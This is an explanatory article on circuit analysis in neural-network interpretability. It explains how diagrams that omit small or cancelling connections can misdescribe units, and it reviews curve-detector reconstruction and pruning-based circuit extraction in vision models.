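# Circuit analysis in isolation and the influences it can miss

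## Features, circuits and the case for studying small parts

Mechanistic interpretability is the effort to explain a neural network's internal computations in terms a person can follow. Large networks contain billions of adjustable numbers, too many to read at once, so researchers usually explain one piece at a time. They pick out a small set of internal parts, map the connections between them, and work out what this piece, called a circuit, computes. The rest of the network can change how strongly those parts respond, so an explanation may fit a circuit on its own but misdescribe the same parts in the running network.

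### How a network computes

A neural network consists of many simple calculators, called units or neurons, arranged in a sequence of layers. For a given input, each unit outputs one number, its activation. The unit calculates this number by multiplying each activation it receives from the layer before by a weight, then adding up the products and a constant called the bias. Each connection has its own weight. If the weight is positive, the earlier unit excites the later one; if it is negative, the earlier unit inhibits it. A program sets the weights during training by running the network on many examples and adjusting the weights until the outputs are close to the right ones. Parts of the network that come before a given unit in the calculation are upstream of it, and parts that come after are downstream.

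Many networks then apply a threshold, the ReLU (short for rectified linear unit), which leaves a positive total alone and turns a negative one into zero:

activation = max(0, w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + b)

Here a₁ to aₙ are the activations of the earlier units, w₁ to wₙ are the weights on their connections, and b is the bias. Because of the threshold, a unit can receive a lot of excitation and still output nothing if the inhibition is slightly larger. A unit "fires" when its activation is well above zero.

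Research on circuits began with InceptionV1, an image classifier with around 10,000 units. The early articles, published in the online journal Distill, described that number as large but within reach of a group effort. Each unit applies the same weights at every position in the image, an operation called convolution. The connection between two units is a small grid of weights, five by five for example, with one weight for each relative position, so a unit can respond to where something appears as well as whether it appears.

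Language models, the networks behind chatbots, mostly use a different design called the transformer. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each one as a list of thousands of numbers (Lee 2024, *Anthropic decoded the vectors Claude uses to represent abstract concepts*). At every token position, the model keeps a running list of this kind, called the residual stream, and each layer adds to it without overwriting what is there. Attention layers move information between positions. In an example from *Tracing Thought in Language Models*, information from the word "Texas" reaches a word three places later. Each attention layer contains several attention heads that run in parallel, and each head computes an attention pattern, a set of weights that determine how much it takes from each earlier position. MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers work on one position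 at a time, and their units multiply and add much as the units of an image network do.

### Features and the units that carry them

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as the presence of a curve or a wheel. Sometimes a single unit carries it. In other cases researchers have to read it off as a direction, meaning a weighted combination of several units in one layer. Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2022), in *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs*, write this as

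f(x) = F(x) · f̂

where F(x) is the list of all activations in the layer for the image x, and f̂ is the list of weights that defines the direction. The dot stands for multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. If f̂ holds a single 1 and otherwise zeros, the feature is just one unit.

Some features sit in a single unit, such as a car detector in a middle-to-late layer of InceptionV1. In *Zoom In*, the essay that launched the circuits programme, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) describe how the network builds this detector from features in earlier layers. The unit responds to windows at the top of its patch of the image and to wheels at the bottom.

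Other units are harder to describe. Olah and colleagues point to one in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. They call units that respond to several unrelated things polysemantic. Such units make connections hard to interpret. If a unit with five meanings connects to another unit with five meanings, the single weight between them represents 25 possible relationships, which can't be considered individually.

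The essay explained this mixing with superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has units by spreading each feature over many units. As evidence, Olah and colleagues pointed to the layer after the car detector, where they found no pure car unit. The car feature instead seemed to spread over several units that mostly detected dogs. They reasoned that cars and dogs seldom appear in the same picture, so a later layer could still tell the two apart and the network would save units. This is geometrically possible because a space with n dimensions has only n directions that are all at right angles to one another but exponentially many that are nearly so. People often use polysemanticity and superposition as synonyms, and two conversations in which this happened led to the LessWrong post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*. Polysemanticity is something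 researchers observe when they look at what makes a unit fire, and superposition is one possible explanation of it.

For several years most of the field accepted that explanation. Anthropic (2023) argued that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding, and much later work replaced neurons with features extracted by a second, specially trained model. In October 2026 Cammarata, who had helped find the car-to-dog circuit, withdrew the original reading. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* reports that nothing downstream reads the combination of dog units as a car. The 2020 interpretation had depended on the mistaken assumption that later units, which were outside the drawing, recover the car from the mixture. The circuit was an early example of how studying a few connections on their own can mislead researchers.

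Cammarata also re-examined the cat-and-car unit and concluded that it detects a V shape, in a passage quoted in the newsletter post *I Can See Everything*. This reading leads to predictions about other images. According to the Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, the unit also fires for pool tables, but not for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. Views of language models have shifted in the same direction. Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of units in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main job, taking positive and negative activations separately, though the figure depends on the threshold for what counts as one job. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, likewise found that researchers can describe neurons concisely and predict how they fire.

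*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines what a unit adds to the model's output rather than which inputs activate it. One unit in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires both for a question about a password-cracking tool (John the Ripper) and for a question about the author of the fourth Gospel. The inputs are unrelated, but the unit contributes the name John in both cases. By this measure, a unit contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases sampled.

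If these findings hold up across models, the labels on the parts of a circuit are more trustworthy than researchers believed a few years ago, but they don't describe how the parts work together. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, told the Hindustan Times that researchers may understand some of what a neuron does and still find it hard to guarantee a complete picture, because a neuron that looks harmless could play a different part when it fires together with another.

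Researchers often use ablation to find out what a part of a network contributes. They replace the part's activation with zero, its average, or its value on some other input, and see what changes. The notes *Neuron Interpretation* describe an experiment on a scene classifier in which removing a single "snow" unit lowered accuracy on the class "ski resort" by 9 to 10%. Ablation tests whether a part's label fits the effect of removing it, and researchers can apply it to one unit or to everything outside a circuit.

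### The argument of *Zoom In*

Olah and colleagues began with an example from the history of science. The microscope gave biologists a new object to study, the cell, and with it a new field. They proposed that the study of neural networks could develop in the same way. Most interpretability work at the time sought one simple explanation of a whole network's behaviour. Olah and colleagues asked what would happen if people instead spent thousands of hours tracing individual units and weights.

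Olah and colleagues made three claims, modeled on the three Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839. The first is that features are the fundamental unit of neural networks and correspond to directions. The second is that weights connect features into circuits, where a circuit is a subgraph made up of a set of features and the weighted connections between them in the original network. Many of the circuits they studied had fewer than a dozen features. They held that people can rigorously study and understand both features and circuits. The third claim, universality, is that similar features and circuits form in different models. They called their own evidence for universality anecdotal and noted that circuits research could continue even if the claim were false. Schwann's third claim, that cells form much as crystals do, turned out to be badly wrong, and they mentioned this because they thought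 a strong version of an idea was worth stating even if it might prove just as wrong.

The evidence for the second claim was that weights make sense once one knows the features they connect. Olah and colleagues were surprised to find that the grid of weights between two curve-detecting units is shaped like a curve, and that the network handles dog heads through two mirrored pathways, one for left-facing heads and one for right-facing heads, which inhibit each other before later units combine them. The car detector's weights likewise match the arrangement of a car.

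Olah and colleagues argue for studying small pieces because it is very difficult to say anything robustly true about the behaviour of a whole network. A whole network is too complicated, and it is not even clear which statements about it would be interesting. They suggest that people therefore often judge an interpretability method by whether it is useful, not by whether it yields true statements. Small subgraphs avoid this difficulty because claims about them can be clearly shown to be false. Someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will change when its weights are edited. For instance, if the account of the car detector above is right, flipping its grids of weights upside down should produce a unit that prefers cars lying on their roofs. Olah and colleagues add that, for a small enough circuit, such questions become a matter of mathematical reasoning.

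They also acknowledge that statements about circuits are much smaller in scope than statements about the model's behaviour. An accurate account of the car detector, for example, is not enough to predict which label InceptionV1 will give a photograph of a street. They hope that, with enough effort, people could break statements about the model down into statements about circuits, so that circuits would serve as a foundation for the rest of interpretability, but they did not carry this out. Getting from parts to the whole remained a worry in work on language models too. A contributor to the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's series of interpretability articles, recalled having once ranked it right behind superposition among the field's open problems.

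The hope depends on the small statements staying true inside the large network, a condition the essay does not emphasize. Statements about a single connection do stay true, to a limited extent. The product of a weight and an activation is a definite amount, and it is added to the later unit's total regardless of the other connections. But the unit's output also depends on the connections that the drawing omits, because the threshold acts on the total.

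### Which connections, and what they are to explain

Hamblin and colleagues, psychologists at Harvard, raise this problem for the car detector. The published circuit builds the feature from three grids of weights, which arrange windows, wheels and car bodies from the previous layer. Studying only those three implicitly ignores all the other connections into the same unit. Hamblin and colleagues ask what justifies the choice of connections and how much of the original feature's activation pattern the simplified circuit preserves. They add that even a perfect answer would leave the wheel and window features in the previous layer unexplained.

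Suppose, with invented numbers, that on one photograph the windows contribute 1.6 to the car detector's total, the wheels 1.2 and the car body 0.5, and that the bias is −1. The drawn circuit then gives an activation of 2.3, a clear response. Now suppose that 200 connections left out of the drawing each contribute −0.01. Each is too small to be worth drawing, but together they subtract 2, so the real activation is 0.3. On a second photograph, the windows, wheels and body might contribute the same amounts while the 200 connections add 2. The real activation would then be 4.3, but the drawn circuit would still predict 2.3.

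This example also shows that the two questions call for different kinds of evidence. A common way to choose connections is to keep the largest weights, but a large weight from a unit that rarely fires matters less than a modest weight from one that fires all the time. Whatever the selection rule, measuring how much of the response survives requires running the simplified circuit on many images and comparing its activations with those of the original unit. Hamblin and colleagues include this comparison in their definition of a feature's circuit, which is a sparse subnetwork whose output approximates the feature's activation. They search for it by pruning (removing connections).

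A circuit in this sense explains one feature, but in much of the work on language models the word means something else. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) describes circuit analysis as the search for sparse subgraphs that correspond to specific behaviours or capabilities of a model. Such a circuit has to reproduce the model's output on a task, for example the right word at the end of a sentence.

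Recent methods combine the two aims. In the approach Anthropic (2025) describes, researchers first identify features and then describe how those features interact to produce the output. In *circuit-tracer*, a software library for this kind of work, Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) characterise a feature circuit as a graph that explains how each feature and each output arose. Such a graph involves claims about what the features are and claims about how they interact, and evidence for one sort does not automatically support the other.

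Explaining the car detector in InceptionV1 is different from explaining the network's labels. An account that reproduced the detector's activation on every photograph would not show whether InceptionV1 relies on it to label a picture "sports car", because the label may also draw on wheels, road surfaces or other features that reach the output by separate routes. A circuit could also give the correct label for every photograph in a test set while the car detector inside it ran at half its normal strength, as long as "sports car" still received the highest score. Checking whether the circuit describes the detector correctly requires comparing the detector's activation inside the circuit with its activation in the full network.

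## Connections that a circuit diagram leaves out

A circuit diagram usually shows a handful of connections into each unit, while the unit itself adds up hundreds or thousands. The effect of the omission is easiest to see with the unit's total split into two sums:

activation = max(0, D + U + b)

D is the sum of weight times activation over the connections in the diagram, U is the same sum over all the others, and b is the bias. Predicting the activation from the diagram alone means computing max(0, D + b), which treats U as zero. A negative bias acts as a threshold. With a bias of −2.5, D + U must exceed 2.5 before the unit outputs anything.

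### How small inputs add up

Suppose a unit with that threshold has three drawn inputs that together contribute 2.4 (the numbers are again invented). According to the diagram, the unit outputs nothing, though it misses the threshold by only 0.1. The unit also has 200 undrawn inputs, each of which contributes either +0.015 or −0.015. The average drawn input contributes more than 50 times as much as any one of these, but the signs of the undrawn inputs determine whether the unit fires.

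If the signs are random, like coin tosses, most of the small contributions cancel. Their sum is typically about the size of one contribution times the square root of their number, here 0.015 × √200, or about 0.2. The total then usually falls between 2.2 and 2.6. It passes the threshold about three times in ten, and even then the activation is typically only 0.1 or 0.2, so the diagram is nearly right in this case.

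If all 200 contributions are positive, they add 3.0, which brings the total to 5.4 and the activation to 2.9. The unit then fires strongly on an input for which the diagram predicts no activation, and more than half of the total comes from connections the diagram omits. If all 200 are negative, the total falls to −0.6, and the unit would stay at zero even if the drawn contributions were twice as large.

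Partial agreement is enough to matter. An activation of 1 takes 137 positive and 63 negative contributions, a split that would occur less than once in a million tries if a coin toss decided each sign. The gap between the random and aligned cases also grows with the number of inputs. With 800 undrawn inputs of the same size, the random remainder doubles to about 0.4, while the aligned sum quadruples to 12.

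The omitted inputs of a real unit probably don't behave like coin tosses, because units in vision models often come in families. *A guided tour of the first five layers of InceptionV1* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) notes that a dozen units may detect the same feature in different orientations or colours. A single photograph can activate many members of a family at once, and if their weights to a later unit share a sign, they all push its total in the same direction. The same survey describes a unit that detects black-and-white patches. Almost all of its large weights are negative and come from colour detectors, so it responds roughly when none of the colours is present. A diagram with only the three strongest of these weights would make the unit appear to fire for patches in all the other colours. It would also not explain what excites the unit. Activations after a ReLU are never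 negative, so negative weights can only lower the total, and the excitation must come from the bias or from other, positive weights.

### The long tail of small weights

The researchers chose which earlier units to show in the guided tour's diagrams by the strength of their weights, measured by the L2 norm (the square root of the sum of the squared weights in a connection's grid). To guard against cherry-picking, readers can click on a unit to see the 50 earlier units most strongly connected to it. If the earlier layer had 250 units, this list would still omit 200 of them.

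In *Visualizing Weights*, Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) also generally look at the largest weights. They acknowledge a long tail of small weights that becomes impractical to inspect at some point, and they write "We don't know" about how much of the explanation these weights hold. Olah and colleagues had similarly believed that earlier curve and line detectors were the main part of the explanation for curve detectors, but they also mentioned many smaller weights whose role they did not understand.

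The sizes of the weights often give no clear cutoff for which connections to include in a diagram. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (Distill, 2021) describes fifteen InceptionV1 units that respond to fine texture on one side of their patch and a smooth or blurry area on the other. It sorts the earlier units that feed these detectors into two weighted groups, one for fine texture and one for smooth areas, and displays the top five of each. In the smooth group, the top five weights are 0.44, 0.41, 0.38, 0.36 and 0.34. The fifth is more than three quarters of the first, so there is little reason to expect the sixth to be negligible.

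Voss and colleagues suspected that the small weights matter in important and subtle ways, because a polysemantic unit might carry out one of its several jobs through weights that look minor. Cammarata's later finding that most units have one main job weakens this reason but doesn't remove it, because the passages quoted in *I Can See Everything* allow for small offshoots around a unit's central concept and for some use of weak activations. The arithmetic of the 200 inputs works the same way even if every unit has a single clear meaning. Pruning experiments can measure how much a particular feature degrades when connections are left out.

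Another response is to train networks that have few small weights to begin with. Voss and colleagues saw some hope in this but said it was speculative whether the conclusions would carry over to ordinary networks. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tried it in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, using small language models trained on Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero, leaving about one weight in 1,000 nonzero in the sparsest models. The circuits for 20 simple coding tasks were roughly 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

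Even these circuits have connections that their diagrams leave out. One circuit closes a string of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. Its four main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, of which the circuit uses 9, and a person can check the other 32. A circuit that counts nested brackets is harder to check, because its six channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network but its simplified diagram has only four edges. Gao and colleagues think it would be difficult to trace this circuit without examples of the task to guide them. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, and the attempt to link them to existing models is preliminary. In ordinary language models, a size cut-off also may not separate useful weights from the accidental ones that superposition produces, because the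 two can overlap in size, as Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) discuss in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*.

### What a weight means without its units

A large weight shows that one unit strongly excites or inhibits another, but not what either unit responds to. The exception is the first layer of a vision model, whose weights connect directly to the red, green and blue values of the pixels, so researchers can view them as small pictures. In later layers, the inputs are other units. In *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah describes taking a network apart as two difficult steps, correctly understanding all the units and then understanding the weights that connect them.

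Voss and colleagues use "contextualizing" to mean interpreting weights by what is known about the units they connect. They compare this to a programmer who has only the compiled form of a program and must invent names for the values it stores. In place of names, they mostly use pictures made by feature visualization, in which an algorithm starts with random noise and changes it until a chosen unit responds as strongly as possible. With one of these pictures at each end of a connection, researchers can interpret the grid of positive and negative weights between them, for example as wheels at the bottom of a car.

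Interpreting any connection in the diagram therefore depends on the labels of the two units it joins. The survey of early layers explicitly does not claim that a visualization captures all of a unit's behaviour. *Interpretability of Machine Learning Methods Applied to Neuroimaging* (2022) objects that the images can themselves be hard to interpret, in which case the method only moves the problem from weights to features. The mistaken reading of the dog units in InceptionV1 supports this objection. Researchers can reduce the risk by checking a label against many real images, but they still need the labels before they can interpret the weight.

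Circuit diagrams also leave out connections from unlabeled units, which are of little use in a diagram however large their weights. In the same talk, Olah estimated that the team understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 units quite well, with about 80% coverage in the early layers.

Voss and colleagues also use all the weights into a unit at once. They take the full list of weights at one position in the patch, treat it as a direction in the earlier layer, and generate an image for that direction. For the car detector, the images reproduce the familiar layout of windows above wheels. Small weights contribute to these images along with large ones. But each position gets only one image, so the method fails when a position responds to several very different things.

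### Joining units that are several layers apart

Some connections that matter do not run between neighbouring layers. InceptionV1 has bottleneck layers, which squeeze the activations of many units into a few before an expensive convolution. Units in these layers are often polysemantic, and researchers usually prefer to skip them and connect the wider layers on either side. To do this they use what Voss and colleagues call expanded weights. For an early unit A and a later unit B, the expanded weight is

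Σ (weight from A to m) × (weight from m to B)

where the sum runs over every unit m in the layer between them. In practice the researchers get the same number from a gradient, meaning the change in B per small change in A. They compute it on a copy of the network in which they ignore each nonlinear step, such as the ReLU, or replace it with the closest linear one. The curve-shaped grids in *Zoom In* are already products of this kind, and Olah and colleagues note there that they ignore one ReLU.

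Expanding the weights can reveal a simpler pattern than the individual connections show. One InceptionV1 unit detects black and white at the centre of its patch, and its five strongest inputs are units that distinguish black and white from colour. It is hard to work out the combined effect of these five connections by looking at each one separately. Expanding the weights one layer further back shows that together they detect the absence of colour at the centre.

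The calculation treats every unit in between as if it were switched on. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* acknowledges that this is not a great approximation of the network's behaviour, but says it gives a reasonable idea of how an early unit would influence a later one if the units between them had fired. Whether they do fire depends on the image. *Bilinear Decomposition*, a research page that Lee Sharkey co-wrote, describes this dependence as the main obstacle to understanding a model from its weights, because the only way to find out what a ReLU outputs is to supply an input.

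### The boundary detector

Voss and colleagues give an example in which expanded weights completely hide a strong influence. A unit in an early-middle layer of InceptionV1 detects vertical boundaries between objects. High-low frequency detectors are among its strongest inputs, and it responds to them about equally whether the fine texture is on the left or the right. One would therefore expect the texture units two layers back to have a large effect on it, but the expanded weights between them and the boundary detector are close to zero.

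A small model shows why. Let h be the strength of fine texture on the left side of the patch and l the strength of smooth, low-frequency pattern in the same place. The right side works as a mirror image and can be ignored. Two detectors in the middle layer compare h and l, and the boundary detector adds up their outputs:

f₁ = max(0, h − l)

f₂ = max(0, l − h)

output = f₁ + f₂ = |h − l|

If h is 3 and l is 1, then f₁ is 2, f₂ is 0 and the output is 2. Raising h to 4 raises the output to 3. If instead h is 1 and l is 3, the output is again 2, but raising h to 2 lowers it to 1. When h and l are equal, any change in h also changes the output, so h affects the output on every input.

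Without the ReLUs, the output becomes (h − l) + (l − h), which is zero for every image. The route from h through f₁ has a weight of +1 and the route through f₂ has a weight of −1, so the expanded weight, which is their sum, is zero. A diagram based on expanded weights would therefore leave h out as irrelevant, even though every weight in the model is 1 or −1. Listing the positive and negative routes separately would avoid the cancellation, but would not show which route is active for a given photograph.

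Voss and colleagues mention several techniques for such cases but leave discussing them to a future article. The small model is enough to show what each technique recovers and what it misses.

One approach is to compute the gradient on a particular example with the ReLUs in place. The gradient of the output with respect to h is +1 for h = 3 and l = 1, and −1 for h = 1 and l = 3, so each value is correct only for its own image. The gradient is also reliable only for small changes. On the first image, it implies that removing h would change the output from 2 to −1, but the output actually becomes 1. Gradients miss the influence of inputs to a unit just below its threshold, too. For the unit with a total of 2.4 and a threshold of 2.5, every input has a gradient of zero, including the three drawn ones, although an extra 0.2 from any of them would switch it on.

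Another technique is to find the maximum achievable gradient, the strongest excitation that one unit can exert on another under any input. For h this is +1, so the connection reappears in the diagram. Finding that h can inhibit the boundary detector just as strongly takes a separate search for the minimum, and the maximum doesn't measure how often either case occurs. The search also gets harder as the network gets deeper, since twenty units in between can be on or off in more than a million combinations. Calculating the gradient with every helpful unit on and every unhelpful one off is easy, but it overstates the influence if no real image produces that combination.

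Researchers can also collect gradients from many examples and factor them into a few patterns that account for most of them. In the small model, the gradients with respect to h and l are (+1, −1) on some images and (−1, +1) on others. Averaging them would bring back the cancellation wherever the two cases are equally common. Factoring can keep the cases apart, depending on the method. If the method allows negative coefficients, one pattern covers both cases, and the researcher has to notice the change of sign. If it doesn't, it produces two patterns, one for each direction of the boundary.

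Voss and colleagues describe related problems with factoring weights instead of gradients. For a boundary detector, the basic method puts detectors for both directions into one component, which is then hard to analyse. The components no longer correspond to individual ReLUs, and because each unit gets its own set, they are difficult to assemble into a picture of the whole network. Factoring gradients is also limited by the choice of examples. A route that is active on one photograph in 10,000 will probably not appear in a sample of 1,000, and in a much larger sample it may account for too little of the variation to get its own pattern.

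## Testing a vision circuit by rebuilding and pruning

Leaving connections out of a circuit does no harm if the feature responds the same way without them. Researchers can check this directly for a feature in a vision model in two ways. They can rebuild the circuit from scratch, using only the connections they understand, and compare it with the original. Or they can delete most of a trained network and measure how much of the feature's response remains.

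### Seven lines of evidence for curve detectors

The best-known rebuilt circuit belongs to the curve detectors of InceptionV1. These units sit in an early layer, and each responds to curved lines and boundaries with a radius of around 60 pixels in one orientation. Other members of the family respond to other orientations. Olah and colleagues gave seven arguments that the units really detect curves:

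1. When feature visualization generates an image to excite one of the units, the result is reliably a curve.
2. The photographs that excite a unit strongly contain curves in the expected orientation. Those that excite it moderately tend to contain flawed curves or curves at a slightly different angle.
3. Artificial drawings of curves excite a unit only near its own orientation, whatever the background. Straight lines and sharp corners do not excite it strongly.
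4. If a researcher rotates a photograph that excites one unit, that unit gradually stops firing and the unit for the next orientation starts.
5. The weights into the units amount to a method for detecting curves that a person can follow.
6. The later units that take input from the curve detectors respond to things that involve curves, such as circles and spirals.
7. A person who sets all the weights by hand, following this account, gets units that behave much like the originals.

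Photographs, drawings and generated images show what makes a unit fire but not which connections are responsible, so only the arguments from the weights test a circuit. Olah and colleagues also accepted that a curve detector might occasionally fire for something quite different from a curve, but they thought such cases must be rare or produce weaker activations.

They found in the weights that a curve detector works by matching tangents. At each point along its preferred curve, it has positive weights from simpler detectors whose orientation matches the tangent there, and negative weights from those with the opposing orientation.

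### Setting the weights by hand

Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021), in *Curve Circuits*, turned this description into a working network. Olah wrote a small Python program that set the weights of hundreds of units across five layers, starting with edges and lines and building up to curves. The circuit has roughly 50,000 parameters (weights and biases). He avoided looking at the trained model while writing the first version, which reduced the risk of copying something he didn't understand.

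This is a demanding test because the rebuilt network contains only weights that a person can explain and leaves out the unexplained small ones. If its units respond like the originals, the understood part is enough to produce those responses on the inputs researchers tested.

Cammarata and colleagues found that the hand-set units approximated the natural ones on drawn curves across a range of radii and orientations. Drawn curves are much simpler than photographs, however, and the hand-set network lacked the original's robustness to texture. It also worked only in grayscale, so it could not reproduce the original units' preference for curves with different colours on the two sides.

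A preliminary experiment replaced the trained curve detectors in InceptionV1 with the hand-set units. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, reviewed it in *Comments on OpenPhil’s Interpretability RFP*, a response to a funder's request for research proposals. Setting the curve detectors to zero lowered the network's accuracy by 3.3%, and the hand-set units recovered half of that loss. Neel Nanda is more generous in *200 COP in MI*, a list of open problems, where he writes that the replacement mostly recovered the original performance. The figure of half is more specific and safer to rely on. Nanda also lists as open problems how to add colour and how much of the performance a hand-coded version can recover.

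Christiano thought that replacing part of a network without losing performance was the right goal, and that success would be stronger evidence than anything else then known about neural networks. But he had doubts about this experiment. The sample was so small that the measured effect could be mostly noise, though he didn't think all of it was. He also thought curve detectors might be among the easiest units to rebuild.

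His most interesting objection is that the baseline, a network with units stuck at zero, may perform much worse than a network that never had those units. In that case, a replacement that only gets the rough level of activity right could recover half the loss without detecting curves well. Comparing the hand-set units with a cruder replacement, such as each unit's average activation, would show how much of the recovery depends on detecting curves.

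The missing half could come from the lack of colour, the poor handling of texture or the many small weights that the rebuilt network leaves out, and the experiment cannot separate these causes. Christiano advised completing the reconstruction for a single orientation. He would let researchers replace a unit with any efficient function of the earlier units, instead of setting weights in the original architecture, and revise the function whenever its output differs from the real unit's.

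Later work also suggests that there is more to rebuild than the individual units. Gorton (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to InceptionV1. These models rewrite a layer's activations as a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once. Gorton found additional curve detectors that the unit-by-unit study had missed, and they filled gaps in the range of orientations. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) used a method that groups several directions into one block. It recovered the whole family as a single feature that is active for curves at every angle, with the angle encoded inside the block. On this account, the individual units are fragments of one circular representation, so a hand-set copy of the units could match each fragment and still miss orientations that the network represents between them.

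### Pruning a network down to one feature

Rebuilding requires someone to understand the feature first, and it took experts a lot of work for one family of units. The pruning method of Hamblin and colleagues needs no prior understanding. It starts from the trained network and asks which connections a feature can do without. In symbols, the aim is to

minimise Σᵢ |f(xᵢ; θ) − f(xᵢ; θ̄)|

where f is the feature's activation, x₁ to xₙ are the images, θ is the full set of weights and θ̄ is the pruned set. There are two conditions. At most κ entries of θ̄ may differ from zero, and each entry must equal either its original value or zero.

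The second condition rules out retraining. Engineers who prune a network to save computation usually remove some weights, retrain the rest and repeat. Retraining would let the remaining weights learn to do what the deleted ones did, producing a new network. Without retraining, anything Hamblin and colleagues find must already be present in the original.

Hamblin and colleagues prune kernels, the small grids of weights that connect one unit to another, because each kernel is one line in a circuit diagram. Trying every combination is infeasible, since there are, for example, more than 10⁴³ ways to choose 13 kernels out of 12,864. They therefore score each kernel by estimating how much the feature would change without it, and keep the kernels with the highest scores.

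Their preferred score, ActGrad, comes from a straight-line approximation. Let a be the number that a kernel contributes at one position in an image, and let ∂f/∂a be the gradient of the feature with respect to it. If the relationship were a straight line, setting a to zero would change the feature by a × ∂f/∂a. ActGrad takes the size of this product, ignoring its sign, and averages it over all the positions at which the kernel operates:

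score = average over positions of |a × ∂f/∂a|

A kernel that contributes 0.5 with a gradient of 2 thus scores 1 at that position. A kernel with large weights scores zero if the unit it reads from never fires on the chosen images, or if nothing it does reaches the feature. The whole procedure has six steps:

1. Choose a feature and a set of images.
2. Run the full network on each image and record what every kernel contributes.
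3. Work backwards from the feature to get the gradient for each contribution. A convolutional unit has an activation at every position in the image, so Hamblin and colleagues add up their absolute values and take the gradient of the sum.
4. Compute each kernel's score on each image and add the scores across images.
5. Keep the κ kernels with the highest totals and set the others to zero.
6. Run the pruned network on the images and compare the feature's activations with the original ones.

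### How much of a feature survives

Hamblin and colleagues tested the method on AlexNet, VGG11, Inception and ResNet18, all trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They also tested a version of AlexNet trained further with a penalty on its weights, which shrank many kernels towards zero and lowered accuracy from 56.6% to 53.0%. In each network they picked 60 units at random from the third convolutional layer onwards. They scored the kernels on 2,000 images, two from each class, and pruned to 13 levels, keeping from 99% down to 0.1% of the relevant kernels, meaning those with some path to the feature.

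The measure of success was the absolute Pearson correlation between the original activations and those of the circuit, where 1 means a perfect linear relationship and 0 means none. ActGrad did about as well as two other gradient-based scores, and slightly better in some cases. One of these, FORCE, recalculates the scores over ten rounds as the network shrinks, which gave no clear advantage. All three did better than keeping the kernels with the largest weights, even in the network trained to have few large ones. This is direct evidence against the common practice of choosing connections for a diagram by size alone.

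Features differed widely in how much pruning they tolerated, which the median does not show. Hamblin and colleagues pruned circuits for all 896 units in the last three convolutional layers of AlexNet. In the version with the weight penalty, every feature kept a correlation above 0.99 after half of its kernels were removed. With heavier pruning, some features degraded quickly, while a few survived even with 0.1% of their kernels left.

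At extreme levels of pruning, a circuit can lose every path from the image to the feature, because choosing kernels one by one does not guarantee that they connect. In the penalised AlexNet, this happened to 5.7% of circuits with 1% of the kernels left, 29.8% with 0.5%, and 80.7% with 0.1%. Hamblin and colleagues assigned these circuits a correlation of zero. Some of those features may have a small connected circuit that ranking individual kernels cannot find.

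One surviving unit is conv3:56, in AlexNet's third convolutional layer. In the full network, 12,864 kernels lead up to it. A circuit of only 13 kernels gave activations that correlated highly with the original unit's on the 2,000 images, and it is small enough to draw in one diagram, all the way back to the pixels. Following the strongest connections suggests that the unit mainly detects a magenta dot in the middle right of its patch. The original unit's feature visualization looks much more complicated, and someone who saw only that picture would probably have guessed a more complex function.

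When pruning removes every kernel into a unit, the unit's bias still adds a constant to everything downstream. Hamblin and colleagues delete these leftover units and their biases from the circuits they draw. The deletion affected the correlation only when fewer than about 10% of the kernels remained. Its effect was usually small, and sometimes it improved the match.

### Separate circuits for different images

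Because the scores depend on the images, the same procedure can find the kernels behind a unit's response to one kind of image. Hamblin and colleagues used this to examine polysemantic units, and considered two explanations for a unit that responds to both cats and cars. The two kinds of image might share a property that people overlook, so that one computation serves both. Or the network might compute the two responses separately and combine them in one unit, in which case pruning should be able to separate them.

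To find suitable units, Hamblin and colleagues took the 300 image patches that most strongly activated each unit, all from different images, and recorded how the rest of the layer responded to them. A unit was a candidate if those responses fell into distinct clusters. One candidate, conv5:9 in the penalised AlexNet, responds to terrier faces and to metal cylinders with horizontal lines. The researchers pruned one subcircuit using the terrier patches and another using the metal patches, then measured the average difference between the original and pruned activations as a share of the original average.

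Each subcircuit kept the responses to its own category under heavy pruning but lost those to the other category much sooner. The two used largely the same kernels in the first layer, which detects simple edges and spots, and diverged in later layers. As a control, Hamblin and colleagues mixed the terrier and metal patches, split them in half at random and pruned a subcircuit for each half. These two subcircuits overlapped heavily, and each preserved the other half's responses about as well as its own. The separation therefore comes from the difference between the categories. A second unit, which responds to monkey faces and written text, could be divided in the same way.

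Cammarata's reading of the cat-and-car unit in InceptionV1 as a V-shape detector is an example of the shared-property explanation, and the pruning test can check it. If one shape accounts for both responses, the subcircuits should overlap heavily. Little overlap would be harder to interpret, because a unit with a single meaning could still have different subcircuits. For example, a unit that detects horizontal stripes might receive input from fur detectors in one set of images and from shiny-surface detectors in another.

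Units that do not seem polysemantic can also contain separate subcircuits. The AlexNet unit conv4:53 appears to detect concentric circles. Hamblin and colleagues drew quarter-circle arcs of many sizes and rotations, and most of them excited the unit. They then pruned a subcircuit for one arc that produced a strong response. The subcircuit still responded to arcs of other sizes at the same rotation, but it lost its sensitivity to arcs at other rotations. A subcircuit pruned for an arc at a different rotation was selective for that rotation in the same way, and the kernels the two subcircuits shared made up less than a tenth of the total. The unit seems to combine separate detectors for differently rotated parts of a circle.

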